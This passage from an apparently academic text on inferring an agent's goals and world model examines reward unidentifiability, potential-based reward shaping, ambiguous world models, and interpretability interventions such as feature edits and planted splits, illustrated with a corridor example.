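| It moves me right | −1 at cell 4 | Minimises the return |
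| Any | 0 everywhere | Presses the right button regardless of reward |
| Any | 1 for pressing the right button | Maximises the next reward |
| Any | −1 for pressing the right button | Minimises the next reward |

The last four rows follow Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions. The false belief in the second row is an extra case that bears directly on the split between world model and goal.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward. Any such program also determines the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of the last three rows. Those rows are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, at least in a reasonable programming language. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward, as in the third row, also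 adds little length. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, and that observation alone can't supply these.

Some ambiguity remains even if we make strong assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an agent whose environment, discount and way of planning are all known. Its behaviour still leaves open any change to the reward of the form

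r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any bounded function of the state. The change lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the agent's choices stay the same. If Φ is the value function of the original corridor, the new reward is 0 for every move to the right and negative for every move to the left (−0.171 in cell 2, for example). An agent that wants to reach cell 4 thus behaves exactly like one that merely dislikes going left.

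The world model can be ambiguous too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows the effects of two treatments on patients' health and blood pressure. Doctors then give patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two world models fit everything the AI has seen but differ on how well the treatments will now work. In one, the first treatment has a 20% chance of a good outcome and the second has an 80% chance. In the other, the chances are 80% and 40%. Because we can't tell which model the AI has, we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

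### What access to the network adds

These results are about behaviour, but interpretability researchers can also look inside the agent. LeWM's rule for choosing actions is in its code, which rules out most of the table's rows for that agent. In a fused policy, editing a belief about the buttons should reverse the agent's moves if either of the first two rows is right, and have no effect if any of the last three is, because in those the agent doesn't use such a belief. The crossed experiment can separate the first two rows, because the red light gives independent evidence of which way the buttons work.

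The third row differs from the first only in its signs, and in both the agent is trying to get to cell 4. The difference matters to someone trying to give a person what they want, since a sign error would lead to the opposite. But it hardly matters for locating a directive representation, because on Millikan's theory its content depends on what training selected it to bring about, which is reaching cell 4 in both cases. Training history therefore partly replaces Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

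Looking inside the network does not fully remove the ambiguity, because a flexible enough mapping can still match the network to almost any algorithm for the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses this worry. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, so incompatible explanations can pass the same test. It recommends restricting the explanations we allow and using more targeted interventions.

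A researcher can follow this advice by choosing a simple form of translation in advance, fitting it on some pairings of goal and buttons, and using it to predict the effects of edits in the remaining pairings. An arbitrary decomposition would be unlikely to predict these effects correctly. If two quite different decompositions both did, the choice between them would indeed be up to the analyst.

Richens and colleagues warn that using edits to show that an agent has a world model is circular, because expecting the agent to respond sensibly to an edit already assumes that it has one. But the experiment only needs to allow for a sensible response, and the absence of one is evidence against a world model.

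### When the tool finds nothing

In the invented example, 10 of the 80 agents with a negative verdict have a split that the tool missed. The other 70 have no split, but for one of two reasons. Their features may be pushmi-pullyu, or they may have no representations of the relevant kind, like an agent that has memorised a response to every picture. The verdict alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but further experiments might:

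| Reading | A known split planted in a copy of the policy | Edits to features across many situations |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is weak | The tool misses it | Another tool finds edits that change either what the agent predicts or what it aims at, but not both |
| The policy has pushmi-pullyu features | The tool finds it | The same edit works in many situations, and always changes prediction and action together |
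| The policy has no relevant representations | The tool finds it | Edits that work in one situation have no consistent effect in others |

Planting a split in a network much like the one being studied tests whether the tool can find it, though a planted split may be easier to find than a natural one. The researcher may also have applied the tool in the wrong place. For example, they may have applied it to single neurons instead of the rotated directions that Saha and colleagues used, or to activations when the separable parts are in the weights, as they seem to be in the Sokoban network.

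To accept the pushmi-pullyu reading, a researcher should find a feature that both tracks something in the world and guides action in ordinary runs, and show that removing it impairs the agent. Failing to separate description from direction is not enough, because a parasite feature can pass a swapping test without doing either job.

It is harder to tell whether an edit has changed a prediction, because many fused policies don't output predictions. If the policy has a critic, the researcher can check the critic's estimate, as in the Sokoban network. Without a critic, she has to rely on a probe, which may pick up information that the policy never uses. She could then easily mistake a feature that only triggers an action for one that also describes the world.
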